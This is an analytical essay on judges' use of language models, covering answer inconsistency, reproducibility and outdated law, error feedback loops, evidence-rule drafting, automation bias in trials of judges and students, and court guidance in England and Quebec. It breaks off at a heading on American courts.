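A judge who asks the plain question at the top will usually get the model's majority decision, and no judge is likely to ask the question at the bottom. But just swapping options A and B raised the rate from 24% to 39%, and a party's lawyer could easily choose the more favourable order.

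Some of the weaker models contradicted themselves because they gave the same answer regardless of the question. Three of the 15 gave the same decision in all 138 disputes when asked the plain question, and two of those always decided that the policy covered the loss. A model that answers yes to every question will also answer yes when asked whether John is *not* covered.

GPT-4 was the most consistent model. On average, 82% of its answers agreed with its own majority decision, though its answers were unanimous in only five disputes. It also came closest to the views of some 1,300 Americans who had judged the same disputes. After the researchers adjusted for its tendency to favour one side, its answers to the plain question matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". It was still wrong in about one dispute in six, which is too often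 for a tool whose only purpose is to report what ordinary people think.

Irrelevant text can also change an answer. Carissa Chen, then a fellow at Harvard Law School, sent more than 800,000 queries to 16 commercial models, using 100 historical questions of interpretation. Adding the remark that red is the best colour in the world influenced the answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. She also concluded that the same product might answer an identical question differently within a few months. Chen sees one possible use for the models, because agreement among many of them under many phrasings may show that a meaning is clear. Her example is whether a car is a vehicle, but courts rarely need help with such questions.

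### Are newer models steadier?

Newer models appear to be more consistent when given the same question repeatedly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made the same legal choice in all 200 runs of the car-accident case, whereas GPT-4o changed 24 of 100 outcomes in the war-crimes appeal when researchers repeated the experiment. The comparison is rough because the cases were different.

It is unknown whether the newest models are also more consistent when a question is rephrased. None of the 15 models Purushothama and colleagues tested is newer than 2024, and nobody appears to have given the nine phrasings to the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4 did better than much smaller models, which is a reason to expect improvement. But better models would not necessarily agree with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were each consistent about the trampoline but gave opposite answers.

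Precedent would hide some of this inconsistency without fixing its cause. Suppose one trial judge asks a model whether a carpet burn is "ordinary wear" and gets the answer yes, while a judge in the next county words the question differently and gets the answer that it is damage. Once the appeal court settles the point, every judge in the state must give the same answer. But if the appeal court also relied on a model, an answer that depended on how the question happened to be worded could become the rule for every tenant in the state, and it would be as hard to remove as any other precedent.

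### When the model is gone before the appeal

A litigant who loses because of Bard's answer cannot ask Bard again, whereas one who loses because of a dictionary definition can look for a better definition in the same edition. The Fifth Circuit ruled in the Mississippi DEI case fifteen months after the first order. At the recent pace, ChatGPT's default model would have changed about four times in that period.

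Newsom did more than most people to preserve a record, printing his questions and the models' answers in an appendix to *Snell*. But the appendix does not date the queries, and only a year later Nielsen and colleagues found it hard to establish exactly what he had done and when. In *Deleon* he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means and found a "common core" in the answers, the use of tangible force. He had to read the thirty answers and decide what they had in common, so the result still depended on his own judgment.

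Being able to reproduce an output matters only if the decision relies on it. If a judge uses a model to find a case and then reads the case, an appeal court can read it too, even if the model no longer exists. But if the judge cites the model's answer as evidence of what a word means, that answer becomes part of the reasons for the decision, and an appeal court can read it but can't test it once the model is gone.

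### Law the model learned too early

Developers stop collecting training text some time before they release a model, so a model without a search tool has no information about later rulings. Even text collected after a precedent is overruled may mostly state the old rule. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, American judges deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but four decades of opinions, briefs and textbooks that state the old rule are still available as training text, and much less text states the new one. A model trained on this text may therefore revert to the old rule. This follows from how models learn, but the size of the effect on overruled American cases would need testing.

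Retrieval can supply current law, but it sometimes fetches overruled cases too. The newest law is also not always the one that applies, as the Thai social security case showed. Linna and Linna point out that using the version in force at the time matters especially in criminal cases, where it protects people from punishment for acts that were legal when they did them. Some sections of a new statute may also take effect at once and others years later. The judge therefore needs the law as it stood on a particular date, but a model has learned from texts of many dates mixed together.

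### Binding reasons and passing remarks

The binding part of a judgment is the reasoning necessary to its result, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*. Passing remarks, called *obiter dicta*, are not binding. Suppose the appeal court that ruled on late landlords added that a landlord who posts an incomplete list on time "might fare no better". No landlord in that case had posted an incomplete list, so the remark is not binding. A model might still summarize the ruling as holding that landlords who post late or incomplete lists forfeit all deductions. Each part of that summary would have a source in the judgment, but a trial judge who relied on it would apply a rule about incomplete lists that the appeal court did not establish.

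Linna and Linna count distinguishing the binding part of a judgment from the rest among the main difficulties for AI in judging. Judgments seldom label their binding part, and later courts work out how far it reaches, often over many years, by deciding which facts mattered. A model also has to identify which courts bind which others and whether the highest court is bound by its own decisions, and these rules vary from country to country. Linna and Linna argue from how law works and offer no measurements. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedents that researchers gave it in *Judge AI*, so determining which part of a long judgment is binding is a harder task for a model than following precedent.

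### Rulings that train the next model

Critics also fear that models' mistakes could enter the training data of later models. If a model misstates a rule while drafting part of a ruling and the judge misses the mistake, the published ruling carries it into the public databases from which developers collect training text. A later model trained on that ruling is more likely to repeat the mistake, and another judge who finds the same statement in both the model's draft and a published case has less reason to doubt it. Harmless habits of phrasing could spread in the same way, until judgments from different courts sound alike.

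Nobody has yet shown the whole loop happening, but parts of it exist. Courts have issued orders containing false material from models, and Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he was adding "all court cases" to the training text of his company's chatbot, Grok. *Snell* may already have started a small loop. ChatGPT's answer about trampolines is now printed in a federal judgment and has been discussed in many articles, so if a newer model calls a trampoline landscaping, it may do so partly because it was trained on that answer.

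Some simple arithmetic shows what the danger depends on. Take the worst case, in which models draft every ruling on some point and learn only from the previous round of rulings. Let x be the share of those rulings that state the rule wrongly, a the share of new mistakes that the model adds, and c the share of wrong drafts that judges catch. In the next round, the share of wrong rulings is

(1 − c) × (x + a)

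Suppose a model that learned only from correct rulings would get a share a of its drafts wrong, and judges catch a share c of the wrong drafts. The share of wrong rulings would then be a(1 − c). If the model also learns from the wrong rulings, that share settles at a(1 − c)/c, which is 1/c times as high. If a is 1% and judges catch half of the wrong drafts, the share of wrong rulings rises from 0.5% to 1%. If they catch only a tenth, it rises from 0.9% to 9%.

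Real conditions are milder, because models also learn from centuries of human writing and appeals remove some mistakes after publication. Judges copied each other's errors long before computers, but a model could spread them faster, since it can put the same misstatement into hundreds of drafts before the first appeal is heard.

### Rules on AI at the pace of rules

Courts' rules on AI have also changed slowly. The committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence has been working on AI since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. It published a proposed Rule 707 for comment on 15 August 2025. The rule concerns AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, such as a program's finding that two works of art are similar. The party would have to show that the output is reliable, as it would for an expert's opinion. The committee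 held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

At that meeting, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that commentators disagreed about whether the problem existed yet and whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence", require advance notice, and require an expert except in exceptional circumstances, then set it aside for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

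The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. If Rule 707 takes effect in mid-2029, nearly six years will have passed since the committee began, enough time for ChatGPT to go through about twenty default models at its recent pace.

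A witness at the January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules argued that taking extra time to get the rule right was well worth it, because judges' experience would improve the text. Bloomberg Law likewise suggests that waiting may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. On deepfakes, meaning convincing fake recordings or documents made with AI, the evidence so far supports waiting, since only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported having dealt with the issue. Furman acknowledges that technology moves quickly and rule-making slowly, so the committee is drafting a deepfake rule that it can propose without delay if needed. That is a sensible compromise, although approval would still take years.

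Some rule-makers have made progress. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

The American drafts cover evidence from the parties, not a judge's own use of a model, but they offer a possible standard for it. Under the note to Rule 707, judges should ask what records a system keeps and whether its output "can be reproduced or audited". A party who offered Bard's answer about trampolines as expert evidence would have struggled to answer these questions.

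### Delay, dictionaries, logs and pilots

Supporters of AI in courts reply that slowness is often an injustice. Brazil's courts have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases. In Washington, D.C., an appeals judge noted in 2025 that his court had been short of judges for more than a decade and that models might one day help. These are good reasons to want faster courts, but delay in hearing cases is different from slow change in the law. A tenant who waits two years for a hearing gains nothing from the delay, but she does benefit if the rule stays the same in the meantime. A model that transcribes hearings or sorts files can reduce the delay without affecting the rule. The frictions between fast-changing models and slow-moving precedent remain, but they are a poor reason to keep models out of work in which they hardly arise.

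Another reply is that courts have absorbed new tools before. Judges once worried about "dictionary shopping", or picking whichever dictionary supports the result they want, but they went on using dictionaries. Waldon and colleagues see "prompt shopping" as a new form of the same risk. The comparison weakens the objection from inconsistency, since the older tools also let a judge choose. But it does not resolve the problem of reproducibility, because a printed dictionary remains available unchanged and a model may not. It also undercuts one of the main reasons for consulting a model, which was to be more objective than a judge choosing among dictionaries.

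Freezing the model and logging its use address reproducibility directly. Waldon and colleagues recommend using open models, which a court can download and keep, and recording the settings. One setting is the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices so that the same prompt produces the same text again. Nielsen and colleagues demonstrate ChainForge, a free program that sends many versions of a question to several models and saves all the questions and answers in a timestamped file. An appeal court could use this file to see what the judge saw and whether other phrasings gave other answers, though the model would still be sensitive to wording.

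Freezing a model preserves the version a court used, but the model then falls further behind as the law changes. The court can limit this problem by updating the collection of cases that the model searches, as long as it also keeps dated copies of the collection.

Linna and Linna propose introducing AI in stages, starting with simple cases and moving to complex ones only when better methods exist. Mistakes would then surface in small disputes before they could affect large ones, which would restore some of the testing that precedent gets from developing slowly. Staging would also slow any feedback loop, since fewer rulings would contain a model's text. But a pilot tests only the version of the model it uses. If the developer replaces that version halfway through, the court has to repeat at least part of the test or rely on results from a model it no longer uses.

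Judges may also do the reverse of what the plan intends. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, when the usual sources haven't settled the question, and a model's answer is least likely to be stable in those cases. Newsom, for example, had thought about the trampoline for "hours and hours (and hours)" before he asked ChatGPT.

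## Whether judges catch a model's mistakes

Defenders of using models as tools usually argue that a judge reads and corrects the model's draft before signing it. This only works if the judge notices the mistakes. The Mississippi order is a poor test of this because, by the judge's account, nobody reviewed the draft. Experiments in which judges or law students work with a model's output provide better evidence.

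### Why a wrong draft is easy to accept

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It does the most harm when it leads someone to a wrong answer they would have got right alone. Anchoring is a related tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion one sees, even a plainly irrelevant one, such as the number on the rigged dice in the sentencing experiment that Liu cites. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible Judgments* describes a study that found anchoring among 167 US federal magistrate judges, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists several more studies.

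Careful reading protects against automation bias but may not protect against anchoring. Suppose the judge in the deposit case finds that the tenant caused the delay, so the landlord may deduct something for the burn. Working alone, the judge would have allowed $300. The deduction in the model's draft is $900, which the judge thinks is too much and cuts to $700. The tenant loses $400 more because of the number in the draft, even though the judge read it critically.

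A clerk can discover that a cited case does not exist, or that a letter's date differs from the one in the draft, without knowing who should win. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) is therefore too strong as a general rule in saying that people need to know the correct answer beforehand to identify a model's errors. But to see that a draft has misread the exception for delay, the clerk must work out what the exception means, and to see that it omits the leading case, the clerk must redo the research.

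Lawyers often struggle to understand a model's answer on a complex or unfamiliar issue well enough to evaluate it, according to *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026). Junior lawyers have the most trouble, and in judges' chambers recent graduates and interns often do the checking. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly criticizes professional rules for leaving the evaluation of legal AI to the people least able to do it, without guidance on how models tend to fail on legal tasks.

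Some judges ask a model only questions whose answers they can check. Law360 reports that several of the 13 early adopters interviewed by the National Center for State Courts compared the model to an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Several also avoided using it for legal research because checking the results took as long as the model had saved.

Warning people about a model's weaknesses doesn't always make them check its work. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its math. Encountering errors may prompt more checking than warnings do. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students.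 Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. However, careful students may also find more fabrications because they check more.

### A trial with Pakistan's judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment on working judges. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of Pakistan's total, into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lessons on using it, with practice in checking its answers against the sources. A second group of 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

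Access without the lessons had little effect. Judges who took the lessons sent JudgeGPT about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had only the general course. In a district where about a fifth of the judges had received early access and lessons, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases barely changed.

The speed result is less certain than one would expect from a randomized trial. Pakistan publishes these records by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues had to compare districts over time, with only one year of data after the lessons began. The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them must have resolved almost a third more cases.

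The appeal figures are weak evidence of how many mistakes the judges missed, because many losing parties never suspect an error or can't afford to appeal. Reversals would be better evidence, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for them.

The study used a GPT model to compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the trial. The model preferred the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges who had JudgeGPT and the lessons, against 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the model about as often as with each other. This is reasonable evidence that the opinions read better. It cannot show whether they match the evidence in the case, because a reader comparing two opinions does not see that evidence.

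Nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs asked for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order without much guidance. The lessons led judges to use it more to improve and summarize text and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are more likely. But many judges evidently used JudgeGPT for more than the support it was meant to provide.

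Mehmood and colleagues did not count how many of JudgeGPT's mistakes the judges accepted, and nobody else appears to have done so with sitting judges. A direct test would give judges drafts in their own field that contain known errors, keep their workload as usual, and count the errors they leave uncorrected. Nobody has tested whether judges check less after months of mostly correct drafts, or how often they notice that a summary has left something out.

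### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The best count of model errors that reviewers accepted comes from a study of law students. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the debtor never replied to the lawsuit. The creditor wins such a case by default if its papers meet certain legal requirements, and no opponent looks for faults in them. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Its staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements.

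The researchers used GPT-4.1 to build a tool that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and shows the passage it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the tool. Trained research assistants had already read every case three times, independently, to establish the right answers.

Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. The table gives the share of correct decisions on the five requirements for which the tested cases contained defects.

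| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and claim not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Every sale of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Creditor asks for no more than it claimed at first | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students improved mainly because the assistant was better than they were. Students using the assistant beat the assistant alone by one to three points on four requirements and did slightly worse than it on the fifth. Worledge and colleagues report that these students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided.

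The students must also have overruled correct advice, adding nearly as many errors as they removed. Averaged over all seven requirements in the study, the assistant was wrong about 7% of the time. If the students had corrected more than half of those mistakes and changed nothing else, their error rate would have been less than 4%, but it was about 6%.

Catching rare defects matters more than average accuracy. Each group did 18 reviews in which the creditor had asked for too much money. The assisted students noticed the error in 17 of them, and the unassisted students in 11. Each group also did six reviews in which the creditor had not proved every sale of the debt, and noticed the gap in only three. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates.

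The students had advantages over the court's staff, including a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, but they were new to the work. The questions were also narrow, and most had an answer on a page of the file. A judge can't decide whether the tenant "caused the delay" by opening a highlighted page.

### What risk scores can and cannot tell

Older evidence comes from statistical risk scores like COMPAS, some of which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews two randomized trials of one such score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, preliminary results showed little effect on judges' decisions. In Polk County, Iowa, judges more often released people without requiring bail money but also more often set high bail, and reoffending did not change.

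Judges in Virginia followed the risk scores selectively. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that, in a study of over 50,000 convictions, a recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. An earlier Virginia study, which Nielsen and colleagues summarize, found that judges departed from the scores to be more lenient to young defendants and less lenient to Black ones, and that the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall.

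These judges often didn't follow the scores, but a busy judge would probably accept a draft more readily than the trials of scores suggest. Ignoring a score adds no work, because the judge writes the decision anyway. Rejecting a draft means writing a new one, while accepting it takes only a signature. A reader can, however, check a draft's statements against the file, whereas what one defendant does can't disprove a score that puts the risk of missing court at 30%.

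### Ten flawed orders in a thousand

Even a careful reader lets some errors through. Assume that a model drafts 1,000 orders, that 5% have a serious flaw, and that judges catch 80% of the flawed ones. The number of flawed orders that courts issue is

orders × share flawed × (1 − share caught) = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10

All of these numbers are assumptions, including those in the table, which shows what happens when they change.

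| Draft orders | Share flawed | Share of flawed drafts caught | Flawed orders issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 60% | 40 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 50% | 10 |

If judges read 2,000 drafts in the hours they used to spend on 1,000, they have half as much time for each. To keep the number of flawed orders at ten, they would still have to catch 90% of the flawed drafts. In Los Angeles, the research assistants who determined the correct answers needed 14 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys have.

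The last row assumes a much better model and a less attentive reader. A judge sees 19 sound drafts for every flawed one when 5% of drafts are flawed, and 99 when 1% are. The judge might naturally read less closely after so many sound drafts. In this example, the decline in attention and the extra volume cancel out a fivefold improvement in the model.

Ten flawed orders per 1,000 may still be fewer than a court issues now. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% and reduced the amount in 10%. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects that should have led to refusal, or about 65 per 1,000. A procedure that let through ten per 1,000 would greatly improve on that, but it would produce five times as many flawed orders in a court whose judges make only two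 such mistakes per 1,000 without a model. Few courts know their own error rate, so most can't tell whether the procedure would reduce their mistakes.

The ten mistakes that get through will mostly be misread rulings and missing evidence, because software and attentive clerks will remove most of the invented cases.

### Deciding before drafting

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has a model draft a ruling, but only after he has reached his decision and only in areas of law he knows well (Wu, 2026, *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Washington Post). Deciding first makes the model less likely to influence who wins, and knowing the law makes the judge more likely to notice when the draft misstates it.

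But Rodriguez also uses AI well before he decides. Before a hearing, he has it turn the filings into a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, which he says would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In an age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the model to find statements that appear discriminatory. He says he also does his own preparation. But if the model misses a remark in a long deposition and Rodriguez doesn't find it himself, deciding before drafting won't correct the omission.

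In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel advises judges to review the record, hear the arguments and struggle with the hard questions before they turn to AI, because early use can magnify confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He also suggests that judges start using AI on issues where they know the answer.

Nobody has tested either order on sitting judges. The closest experiment used about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, and its results partly favour starting with the model. Half the students had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help them state a legal rule from five sources. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that this gave them an advantage of 50% to 70% at this stage. When both groups then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, the students who had used it earlier still did better. Daniel Schwarcz, one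 of the researchers, thinks AI had helped them understand the legal framework, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

That is good evidence for using a model to learn an unfamiliar field. It is weaker evidence for using one to decide cases, because the students were advising one side and the experimenters had chosen the sources. If a model omits a source, the judge has less to base a decision on.

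In the last stage, every student revised the second memo with Gemini. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that they had 20 minutes. Weak memos tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a memo that scored well partly by luck will tend to score lower the second time anyway, and no group revised without AI for comparison. However, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found a similar pattern with GPT-4 on law exams, where the weakest students did better and the strongest did worse. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time, which is when an overloaded court would most want to use it.

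These trials show that models have become more useful. In Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports a trial with 127 students in which two newer AI tools improved quality in four of six tasks. So the case for judge-first drafting rests more on research into anchoring and the legal need for the judge to decide than on any trial in which it produced better rulings.

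### A full draft or a list of points

Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that starting from a draft always saves time because the judge can go back and add relevant facts and more case law. The risk is that a judge who looks for authorities to add to a finished argument will tend to find ones that support it.

Instead of a draft, a model could give the judge a list of points, each with its source, and leave the judge to write the argument. In the deposit case, the list might contain the date the tenant left, the date she gave her address, the date the landlord posted his deductions and the ruling on landlords who miss the deadline. The judge can check these four points in a few minutes, but in a three-page draft would first have to find them among sentences that sound right.

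No trial has directly compared lists with full drafts. The Los Angeles assistant worked much like a list, and the students who used it were faster and more accurate, but no group received full drafts. Worledge and colleagues chose the design because earlier research had found that free-form explanations make people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that point to checkable evidence can make them rely less on them. The students saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a specific fact. Lists will probably help less with reasoning, where there is no page to point to.

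### What a summary leaves out

Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and students were slower with both than with highlighting alone. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, whose model they tested, and a one-sentence summary is much less than judges now get. Still, the result suggests that help is more useful when it keeps the reader in the original document.

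A summary whose sentences link to the record is safer than one without links, because the judge can check each statement. But the judge can't use the links to find what the summary omits. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of the answers, some of which were incomplete.

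An omission is hard to repair because each later step builds on the one before. For example, the judge might rely on a summary of the deposit case that leaves out the tenant's photograph of the burn.

1. At the hearing, the judge does not ask the landlord about the photograph.
2. The judge weighs the tenant's word against the landlord's checklist and finds that she burned the carpet.
3. The judge's notes record that finding, and the model turns them into an accurate draft of what they contain.
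4. A clerk compares the draft with the notes and the summary, and everything matches.
5. If the tenant appeals, the higher court defers to the finding of fact unless she can show that it was plainly wrong.

The judge here decided before drafting and had a second reader, but neither precaution helped, because each check compared a new text with an older one that had the same omission. Finding such an omission requires someone to go back to the file. A court could list every exhibit from its own register and have the judge tick off each one, or send the summary to both parties and ask what is missing. Fixed questions also help. The Los Angeles assistant had to give an answer for every requirement, so missing proof appeared as "not satisfied" instead of being left out.

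### A second reader

After the Mississippi order, Judge Wingate added a second clerk to review every draft. If a second reader catches 80% of what the first one missed, the ten flawed orders in the example fall to two. That rate is optimistic, because the errors left after a first reading are harder to catch. If the second reader catches 30%, seven flawed orders remain.

There is no trial of second readers in chambers either, but the Los Angeles study gives some indirect support. Three trained readers reached their conclusions independently, and the researchers took the majority view as the right answer. Agreement was 97% on whether the creditor had proved every sale of the debt, but only 88% on the last payment date and time limit. When two readers disagree, at least one has made a mistake or the question is doubtful, so it deserves another look.

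Those readers worked separately, whereas a second clerk who starts from the first clerk's approved draft risks the same anchoring as the judge. A court would do better to give the second clerk the file and the disputed questions, and to show them the draft only after they have written down some answers. This takes longer, so a court might reserve it for orders that send someone to prison or take away their home.

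Many trial judges have no clerk to check their drafts, but they could send a draft ruling to both parties and give them a few days to point out errors before it takes effect. The losing side has a strong reason to read the ruling closely, as the state's lawyers did in Mississippi. In a default case, however, the losing side is absent and would not catch the errors.

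## Court rules that limit models to supporting tasks

Judges can adopt habits on their own, such as deciding before drafting, and several court systems now also have official rules or guidance on AI. All of them leave the decision to a judge, but they differ on how much a model may do beforehand. Much of their content is only advice.

### England and Wales

Senior judges in England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023. In October 2026 they added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which comes from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, and sets out a "cautious but positive" approach. Its main requirement, quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026), is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. According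 to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement also bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarizing, preparing presentations and administrative work as tasks for which AI may be useful. It advises against using a model to research new law that the judge cannot verify independently, though a model may remind a judge of law they would recognize. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots don't reason convincingly.

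GPT-5's results in the car-accident case suggest that this last reason is weaker than it was. A limit based on the poor quality of models' work will weaken as models improve. The 2026 statement instead reserves the decision for judges no matter how good the model is.

Under the guidance, judges should also always read the underlying documents. A judge who does so will find the tenant's photograph even if a summary omits it. But reading everything takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

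Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. Without web access, a model may rely on outdated law, which is another reason not to use it for research. Yet in June 2026 Scottish Legal News reported that the Ministry of Justice would trial AI assistants that would research precedents, among other tasks, for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The ministry said that AI would play no role in decisions.

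### Quebec's line between describing and judging

Quebec's courts are stricter. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the heads of the province's courts signed on 31 August 2026, advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, analyze facts, weigh evidence, determine the outcome or draft any part of the reasons. The four chief judges said in a press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026), that AI cannot do even part of the work of judging. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that a Quebec judgment citing nonexistent cases had made the matter more urgent.

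The guidelines allow a model to help only with descriptive selection of material, not normative selection. Descriptive selection reports what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so the judge can check it against the source. Normative selection decides what is relevant, decisive or credible.

In the deposit case, the judge could pick out the key events and have a model arrange them in a chronology, but could not ask it which of the tenant's emails matter or whether her photograph contradicts the landlord's checklist.

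The distinction works well for the chronology, because the judge has already chosen the events, but less well for summaries, which the guidelines also allow. A model that reduces 200 pages of testimony to two has to leave out nearly everything. Choosing what to keep requires a judgment about what is important, so a summary that short cannot be purely descriptive.

Quebec's guidelines allow judges to have a model correct or translate text they have written, but not draft judgments. According to the guidelines, drafts are confidential and no court yet has a secure, authorized tool of its own. The restriction applies even when the judge has already decided the case and the model would have no influence on who wins.

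The province's Superior Court had gone further a year earlier. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported that some 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments in a closed test environment. The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* ruled out automating legal reasoning. An Ontario judge quoted in Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) said that 84% of the participating judges found AI compatible with their role and 89% wanted to keep using it. The group was small, and those percentages would fit 16 and 17 out of 19 judges. They measure satisfaction and give little indication of how many errors the judges caught.

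### Does Quebec tell judges only what to avoid?

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make legal rules usable, agrees with the substance of Quebec's guidelines but not with their form. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he argues that good guidance explains both how to use a tool and how not to use it. He says Quebec's guidelines leave judges to either avoid AI whenever they are in doubt or conclude that no use of it can comply.

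Shniger's best evidence is the guidelines' limits on what judges may give the model. Judges should not enter notes on a pending case or anything protected by law. They should not pass on the parties' documents without first checking their content, origin and format, which the guidelines don't explain how to do. According to an annex, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. Shniger also objects that a purely descriptive summary wastes one of AI's strengths, pointing out inconsistencies.

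The guidelines explain that they are cautious because the courts have no approved tool and commercial tools are largely opaque. The courts also promise regular training. With an optional eight-step checklist in the annex, judges can check whether they formed their own analysis first, kept a record of it, and can trace every decisive fact to its source. This is practical advice, so Shniger overstates his case when he calls the document a list of prohibitions and risks. But the checklist mostly leads to "not recommended" and won't teach anyone how to write a good prompt or test a summary.

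His point about inconsistencies is harder to answer. A model can usefully flag that a witness gave two different dates, and the judge can check both in a minute. Quebec rules this out because the checklist treats judging the coherence of evidence as interpretation. A narrower rule could let a model list conflicting statements with page references and leave the judge to decide which to believe.

Some judges have started writing the kind of manual Shniger wants. eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026) announces a best-practice guide by a professor and four American judges, including Rodriguez and Schlegel.

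### American courts

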